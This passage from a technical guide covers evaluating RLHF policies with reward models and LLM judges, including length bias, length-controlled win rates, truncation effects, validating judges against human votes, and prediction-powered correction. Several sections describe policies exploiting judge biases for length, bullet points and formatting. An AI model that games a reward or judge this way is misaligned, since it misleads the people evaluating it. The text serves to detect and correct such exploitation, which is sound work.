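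Estimating a frontier takes many training runs, and picking each method's best results favours the method with more runs. The rival methods had the larger search in this study, which would have put *ODIN* at a disadvantage.

A regression can make the comparison with a single policy. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, model the probability that GPT-4 prefers a policy's answer to the baseline's as

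σ( A + B tanh(Δℓ/s) + C hₓ )

Here A is the policy's general advantage, Δℓ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and hₓ is the difficulty of prompt x for the baseline. B and C measure how strongly length and difficulty affect the result, and tanh flattens the effect of very large differences. After the formula is fitted, the length term is set to zero and the predicted probabilities are averaged over the 805 prompts.

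The correction made the benchmark much harder to game. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though with a p-value of 0.07 the increase could be due to chance.

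AlpacaEval 2.0 is still used, for example in Mahadik and colleagues' 2026 experiments, and researchers still cite its length control. *ODIN* is less helpful to someone who already has a frozen judge, because it requires training a new reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) objects more broadly that correcting one bias shifts optimisation pressure elsewhere. The PrefBERT policy shows why this is a concern, since its answers were only a third longer than the starting model's but the share with Markdown formatting nearly tripled. Some of that increase may be a real improvement, because the raters often found the formatted answers more readable.

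Length control can be unreliable when a policy's answers are always longer than the baseline's, because the formula has to extrapolate to equal length without any data there. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) suggests this may have affected one of its own models, which wrote 1,883 more characters per answer than the model it started from. Its length-controlled win rate looked too high compared with its result on another benchmark.

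### Adjusting the paired difference

For a frozen reward model, a straight-line regression on the paired differences is enough. With dᵢ for the difference in reward on prompt i and ℓᵢ for the difference in length, in hundreds of tokens, fit

dᵢ = α + γℓᵢ + eᵢ

where eᵢ is what the line leaves unexplained. The intercept α is the predicted difference in reward when both answers have the same length. The fitted line passes through the two averages, so α equals the mean reward difference minus γ times the mean length difference. If a policy gains 0.50 on average, writes 120 more tokens per answer, and the slope is 0.30 per 100 tokens, the intercept is

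0.50 − 0.30 × 1.2 = 0.14

The regression should use differences in score between answers to the same prompt, not raw scores. The judge's scores include an arbitrary constant that varies from prompt to prompt. If that constant is higher for prompts that draw long answers, such as essay prompts, raw scores will rise with length even if length itself has no effect on the score.

The intercept is less precise than the raw mean. Its standard error is approximately

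s √( (1 + ℓ̄²/v) / n )

where s is the standard deviation of the eᵢ, ℓ̄ is the mean length difference and v is the variance of the length differences. Take 200 prompts and the variance of 1.6 from the earlier example. If the length differences have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the standard error is 0.14, compared with 0.089 for the raw mean, and the 95% interval for the intercept runs from −0.13 to 0.41. If they have a standard deviation of only 50 tokens, almost every answer is longer than the baseline's and the standard error grows to 0.23. The wide interval is a useful warning that the data contain few comparisons at equal length.

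Even a precise intercept wouldn't be a causal estimate of the policy's improvement, because some of the extra length may be useful. Suppose the checkpoint's recipes leave out oven temperatures and cooking times, and the new policy adds them. Its answers get longer and better, and the regression attributes much of the gain to length. A policy that pads every recipe with irrelevant remarks could produce the same mean, slope and intercept. Holding length constant therefore removes credit for useful information as well as for padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* makes a related distinction, splitting a win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities independent of length, such as correctness, and "information mass", which depends on length.

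An experiment can separate the effect of filler from that of content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested language-model judges on answers expanded mostly with filler. Three of the judges favoured the padded versions, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44 where zero means no preference, and one slightly disfavoured them (−0.12). With a frozen reward model, researchers can pad the checkpoint's stored answers with about 120 tokens of filler and score them again. If the scores rise by 0.36, filler alone raises them as much as the slope predicts. If they don't change, the slope probably reflects content.

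Some evidence suggests that length corrections remove real errors. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, subtracting the length trend from the scores of 33 reward models raised their average RewardBench result by 3.11 points. The raw mean and the intercept are best reported together because they measure different things.

### When the prompt asks for a style

A long answer can be wrong because the user asked for two sentences. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models follow such requests. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. In one case, a lawyer needs a precise definition of armed robbery, while the organiser of a safety workshop wants to explain it to teenagers. The reward model compares the same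 four answers under each prompt and should prefer a different one each time.

The benchmark's main tables report three measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the suitable answer above an unsuitable one. Best-of-four accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the suitable answer above all three others. Ranking consistency is the share of cases in which it ranks the four answers the same way under three wordings of the same request. A reward model that ranked the four answers the same way regardless of the prompt would have perfect consistency, but its pairwise accuracy would be exactly 50% and its best-of-four accuracy 25%.

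| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed ranking | 50% | 25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |

The Qwen-based model was the best scalar reward model in the test, but it failed to pick the most suitable answer about half the time. On writing tasks, its best-of-four accuracy was 45.2%. Its ranking consistency was only 58%.

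Language models wrote the prompts and answers and did most of the checking, with people inspecting a fifth of the tasks, so some of the "errors" may be matters of taste. Zhou and Li also don't test whether a higher score on the benchmark leads to better policies. But the results make it risky to assume that a reward model will give a long answer a lower score when the prompt asks for a short one.

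### Length caps and greedy decoding

The maximum answer length also affects the mean, and it varies widely between studies. *RainbowPO* (2024), which reports length-controlled win rates for sampled answers, allowed 4,096 tokens, four times the PrefBERT study's training limit of 1,024. The GRM policy's answers averaged 710 words, or roughly 900 tokens, so many would have stopped mid-sentence if the training limit also applied in testing. That might be why the human raters found them incomplete as well as too long.

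A length cap that barely affects the checkpoint can truncate many of the new policy's longer answers. Suppose it cuts off 15% of the policy's answers and 2% of the checkpoint's, and each truncated answer loses 2 points. The policy's mean falls by 0.30 and the checkpoint's by 0.04, so a gain of 0.76 is measured as 0.50. In *Judging the Judges*, the judges preferred a complete answer to a truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. Truncation doesn't always lower the score, however, and a reward model that strongly favours length might barely penalise a missing ending.

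Greedy decoding makes the problem all-or-nothing on each prompt. If the greedy answer reaches the cap, it does so in every repeat of the run, whereas some sampled answers to the same prompt might finish in time. Repetition loops run to the cap as well, and a few of them can overturn the length adjustment. In the earlier example, let 10 of the 200 answers fall into loops that make them 800 tokens longer and cost them 4 points each:

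| | Without loops | With 10 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward difference | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Mean length difference | 120 tokens | 160 tokens |
| Slope per 100 tokens | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Intercept | 0.14 | 0.78 |

The policy has got worse, but its adjusted gain is more than five times as large, because the regression attributes the loops' low scores to length. Very short answers can cause the same distortion. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters but left intact those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but length control without safeguards raised it to 25.9%. Penalising large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%.

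### What to report beside the reward

For both the policy and its baseline, the write-up should give the mean and median answer length, the share of answers that reached the length cap, and the share that contain lists, headings or bold text. The median is useful because a few answers stuck in repetition loops can raise the mean even when the typical answer is no longer. Model families split text into tokens differently, so lengths for policies from different families should be measured with the same tokeniser or in words.

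Researchers should report the intercept with its confidence interval, and fit the regression with and without the answers that reached the length cap. If the two intercepts differ much, or if the cap truncates more than a few per cent of either policy's answers, raising the cap and decoding again is better than relying on the adjustment. Answers stuck in loops will still reach the higher cap, and researchers should report their number separately.

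The regression can include formatting as a second variable, such as the difference in the number of list items. But longer answers usually contain more lists, so it may be unclear which of the two raises the judge's score. Removing the Markdown symbols from the stored answers and scoring them again is a more direct test. Prompts that ask for a particular length or format belong in a separate group, because a longer or more heavily formatted answer may fail to follow the request.

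## Checking the judge against people

Comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on the same pairs of answers can reveal biases that nobody expected, whereas adjusting for length or formatting removes only the biases that someone thought to look for. Developers of older automatic measures of text quality, such as translation scores, have long validated them against human raters. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models do the same job as these measures, but that researchers in the two fields mostly ignore each other's work and repeat each other's mistakes. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the fields. Gehrmann also points out that the paper on InstructGPT, the project that supplied Gao and colleagues' gold model, did not evaluate its reward model.

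A reward model can agree with people on one task but not on another. It can label pairs for training, pick the better of two answers or rank finished policies, and most of the published evidence concerns the first two tasks.

### Nine reward models as trainers

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which measurements of a reward model predict the quality of policies trained with it. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. They then used each of nine reward models to build a training set, pairing the answer it scored highest for each prompt with another chosen at random. They trained one DPO policy on each set and put all nine on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The policies answered at temperature 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding. Over six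 days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes on these policies and three unaltered Llama models, and the researchers converted the votes into ratings similar to Elo.

They had also measured the nine reward models on 16,038 earlier Arena votes between 20 leading chat models. Accuracy here is the share of these votes, apart from ties, that the reward model matches. Rank correlation compares the reward model's ordering of the 20 models with the voters' ordering. The researchers' post *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, named after the benchmark, gives both figures for the harder prompts:

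| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Rank correlation over 20 models | Arena score of its DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
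| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The starting model scored 1178. Four of the nine policies scored clearly higher, and the other five were statistically indistinguishable from it. The best policy would win about 56% of votes against the worst.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of how people ranked the trained policies. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for accuracy and nearly zero for measures that compare rankings of whole models. The figures in the table give similar correlations, 0.71 for accuracy and −0.05 for rank correlation. Judging each reward model by its weakest prompt categories instead of its average raised the correlation for accuracy to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any category where its reward model is weak. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated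 negatively with the human ranking.

Nine reward models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the true correlation could be 0.6 even if the measured one were zero. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of measure and prompt category, which makes it more likely that the highest correlation is large by chance. They caution that the results apply to one base model and to DPO, and that reinforcement learning may need different qualities in a reward model.

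The experiment tests reward models as trainers, so the 0.77 does not measure how well an accurate reward model ranks finished policies. A trainer selects the highest-scoring of 16 answers from the same model, and DPO then trains the policy towards whatever the selected answers have in common. A judge scores one answer from each policy and averages the differences over many prompts. Testing the nine reward models as judges would mean scoring the trained policies' answers with each one and comparing the resulting rankings with the voters'.

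Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models and trained one of the weakest policies, but it ranked the 20 chat models better than the other eight did. In their post, Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy may matter more for ranking single answers, as in training, while rank correlation may matter more for ranking models, as in evaluation.

### Why a judge can be wrong on pairs and right about models

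The judge and the voters disagree on single pairs partly because voters disagree with each other. The best judge in Frick and colleagues' table, a panel of language models, matched only 68.6% of votes on the harder prompts. The judge's random errors matter less for a ranking because they average out over many prompts.

Suppose people prefer policy A's answer to policy B's on a share w of prompts, and the judge contradicts them on a share e, regardless of which policy they preferred. The judge win rate for A is then

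w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(w − 0.5)

The errors shrink A's lead but can't reverse it as long as e is below one half. If people prefer A on 60% of prompts, a judge that is right 70% of the time gives A a win rate of 54%, and one that is right 57% of the time gives it 51.4%. Smaller leads take more prompts to detect. To distinguish A's win rate from an even split with 80% power, we would need 196 prompts with people's verdicts, 1,225 with the 70% judge and 10,000 with the 57% judge.

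This reasoning fails when the errors favour one policy. Let the judge wrongly pick A on a share p of the prompts where people prefer B, and wrongly pick B on a share q of those where they prefer A. The judge win rate for A becomes

w(1 − q) + (1 − w)p

The table compares two judges on a pair of policies for which people prefer A only 45% of the time:

| | Judge with even errors | Judge biased towards A |
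|---|---|---|
| Picks A when people prefer B (p) | 43% | 40% |
| Picks B when people prefer A (q) | 43% | 20% |
| Agreement with people | 57% | 69% |
| Judge win rate for A | 49.3% | 58% |

The biased judge agrees with people much more often, yet it ranks the wrong policy higher. Adding prompts only narrows the interval around 58%. This bias can arise if A writes longer answers, or if training has moved A's outputs towards ones the judge overrates. An evaluator should therefore measure p and q separately, on answers from the two policies being compared.

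Real judges can show the same contrast. A baseline that scores answers by length alone matched 59.8% of the votes on Frick and colleagues' harder prompts, more than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did, but its rank correlation over the 20 models was only 0.34, against 0.95 for Skywork. A preference for length consistently favours the models that write the most, so its errors don't average out.

A good ranking of 20 different chat models is weak evidence of how a policy compares with its own SFT checkpoint, because those two are much more alike. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that a single rating per model mispredicts contests between related models, even when the votes come from people. In its simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between two related models to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, however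 many there were. Human raters should therefore compare the policy's answers directly with the checkpoint's.

### A public reward model ranks 18 chat models

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the frozen-judge procedure. Eighteen recent chat models each answered the same 1,300 user prompts once, and a scalar reward model with fixed weights scored every answer. The models used their default sampling settings rather than greedy decoding.

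The researchers used two reward models, the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and an in-house model with 32 billion parameters. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, had trained the in-house model on more than five million human preferences. For some prompts, the researchers also had pairs of answers in which people had chosen a winner. The last two columns below compare the ranking by average reward with Arena's public rankings, which come from human votes.

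| Prompts | Pairs with a human winner | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, in-house | Rank correlation, public | Rank correlation, in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Other expert questions | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% | not given | not given |

With 195 pairs, the public model's accuracy on coding has a 95% interval from about 50% to 64%, so it may be hardly better than guessing. Its rankings also matched the voters' less closely than rankings that used no reward model and were based only on scores from benchmarks with right answers. Those rankings had correlations with the voters' of 0.76 for coding, 0.68 for mathematics and 0.70 for the other expert questions.

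On the other expert questions, the two reward models differed by only 6 points in accuracy, but their rank correlations were 0.22 and 0.87. Random errors would mostly average out over a few hundred prompts, so the public model probably consistently favours some models' answers. On everyday requests, which are closest to the free-form prompts in a typical preference test, the two reward models' rankings correlated at only 0.25.

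The in-house model's results suggest that a frozen scalar judge can rank different chat models much as people do. The model's advantage may be smaller elsewhere, because Arena's voters produced the reference rankings and the model may have learned the same voters' tastes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't use it.

### A judge that predicted the human result

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automatic comparison that almost exactly matched human raters. The company's in-house arena predicted that its Beam model would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, another open model, and Beam's win rate with human raters was 56.3%.

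The judge in this arena is a prompted language model, not a scalar reward model. It compares two answers using a rubric of nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. Reflection AI searched for a prompt that made the judge agree better with human labels. The judge was not frozen, because Reflection AI periodically recalibrated it as the policy changed. To rate each candidate, Reflection AI compared it with six other models on 455 open-ended prompts and converted the verdicts into Elo ratings.

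Every two weeks, the company collected new human labels on 200 to 300 prompts, with five raters for each pair of answers. For early, weaker checkpoints, the raters' preferences depended most on whether an answer covered the whole request. As training went on, coverage mattered less to them and keeping to the point mattered more. A judge calibrated only on the early answers could have kept giving coverage too much weight. Recalibrating prevents this, but each new version of the judge then has to rescore the stored answers.

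The near-perfect match is partly luck. If the human figure came from one of the usual batches of 200 to 300 prompts, its margin of error would be about 6 or 7 points either way. It also covers only one pair of models. The match is encouraging for developers who keep checking their judge against people, but it doesn't show that a reward model left unchanged throughout a project would do as well.

### What benchmark scores tell an evaluator

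Most people who choose a frozen judge start with a public leaderboard. One of the best known is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth category, Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

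Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the public judge in *DualEval*, scored 78.4% on this benchmark and was among the leaders when it was published. In *DualEval*, however, it picked the same winner as people on only 57% to 71% of pairs. One likely reason is that the benchmark's rejected answers usually contain a definite fault, while two leading chat models often both give acceptable answers, and the preference between them depends on subtler qualities.

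Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 sampled answers on seven tasks, and their benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the picks. The scores predicted training results much less well. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, low scores were some indication of a poor policy, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced almost equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies when they came from a different line of models than the policy. None of these experiments used the reward models to rank finished policies.

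An evaluator can still use the benchmark to rule out weak judges and look for gaps in particular areas. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 96.4% on staying on topic but only 50.0% on precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, so it would be a poor judge for a prompt list full of such requests. The Ties category also matters for paired differences. If a judge strongly prefers one of two equally good answers, a policy that tends to give that answer can appear to have improved.

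Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *R-Align* that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. They trained a Qwen3-8B policy by reinforcement learning with each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. But on separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

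The researchers traced the difference to the reward models' stated reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer has bullet points. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. On one of the benchmarks, HelpSteer3, it affected 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A judge that relies on bullet points can do well on a fixed test but fail once a policy puts them in every answer.

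Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons for this test and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, so the rates depend partly on its judgments. A scalar reward model outputs only a score, without reasons, so researchers can look for such habits only by editing answers and rescoring them.

For a narrow task, a specialised measure may agree with people better than a general judge does. Gehrmann tested several prompted language models on whether a summary's claims were supported by the source article, using 7,793 human judgements. The best had a correlation of 0.50 with the human verdicts, while an older model trained for this task reached 0.59. Two of the strongest language models gave the same verdict 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. The models' agreement therefore reflected shared tendencies as well as the quality of the summaries. Specialised measures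 aren't always better, however. In another test, a translation measure from 2022 did better than GPT-4o on translations from English into Chinese but worse on those from Chinese into English.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Human labels can do more than show whether a judge is trustworthy. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the judge compares two policies on every prompt, and people do the same on a random subset. The average gap between the human and judge verdicts on this subset then corrects the judge's overall result:

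corrected win rate = J + (h − j)

Here J is the judge win rate on all N prompts, and h and j are the human and judge win rates on the n prompts with human labels.

Suppose the judge picks the DPO policy's response over the SFT checkpoint's on 62% of 2,000 prompts. On a random 200 of these prompts, people pick the policy's response 55% of the time, while the judge picks it 63% of the time. The judge overstates the policy's win rate by 8 points on the labelled prompts, so the corrected win rate is 62 + (55 − 63) = 54%.

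To work out the standard error, count each human or judge verdict as 1 if it favours the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Let v be the variance of the human verdicts and g the variance of the gaps between human and judge verdicts on the same prompt. The standard error of the corrected win rate is

√( v/N + g(1/n − 1/N) )

The first term is the variance that would remain if people had labelled all N prompts. The second is the variance added by labelling only n of them, and it falls as the judge makes fewer errors.

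If the judge and the raters agree on 80% of the labelled prompts, they disagree on the other 40. The 8-point gap means the judge was too generous on 28 of these and too harsh on 12. The variance g is 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.194, v is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.248, and the standard error is 3.2 points. The 95% interval runs from 48% to 60%, so the policy may be no better than its checkpoint. Without the correction, the interval would have been 60% to 64%, and the policy would have appeared better.

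A poor judge can make the corrected estimate less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. The labels-only estimate has a variance of v/n, so the correction helps only if g is smaller than v. When the win rate is near one half, the judge and the raters must therefore disagree on fewer than about 25% of prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B would have failed this test on all four kinds of prompt in *DualEval*.

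A weighted version avoids the problem by trusting the judge only as far as its verdicts predict people's:

corrected win rate = h + λ(J − j)

The weight λ is the slope of a regression of the human verdicts on the judge's verdicts in the labelled sample. A useless judge has a slope near zero, which leaves the human result almost unchanged. The table gives the standard errors for the example, in percentage points:

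| Agreement between judge and raters | Human labels alone | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

If the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, the 200 human labels are as informative as about 450 would be without the judge, but at 70% agreement the judge adds little. The weighted version can also use the reward model's paired differences instead of its wins and losses, since the slope converts them to the scale of the human verdicts. The differences may predict people's choices better because they include the size of the judge's preference.

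The correction is valid only if the labelled prompts are a random sample of the whole list. If researchers send people only the prompts where the judge was unsure, the average gap on those prompts won't match the gap elsewhere. Raters must also see the same stored answers the judge scored, without knowing which policy wrote them. When prompts come in groups, researchers should sample whole groups for labelling and use a clustered standard error.

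Researchers need separate labels for tuning the judge and for correcting it, just as they need separate prompts for tuning and testing. They also need new labels for new policies, because a judge that overrates one policy by 8 points may overrate the next by 15. One set of labels can check any number of judges on the same pair of policies, provided nobody used it to tune those judges.

The corrected win rate estimates the result these raters would have given across all the prompts. If they overlook factual errors or prefer confident answers, the corrected rate will reflect those biases. Using several raters per prompt reduces the effect of random disagreement, but not of a bias they share. For specialised requests, a small sample labelled by people who know the subject may be more useful than a larger one labelled by non-experts.
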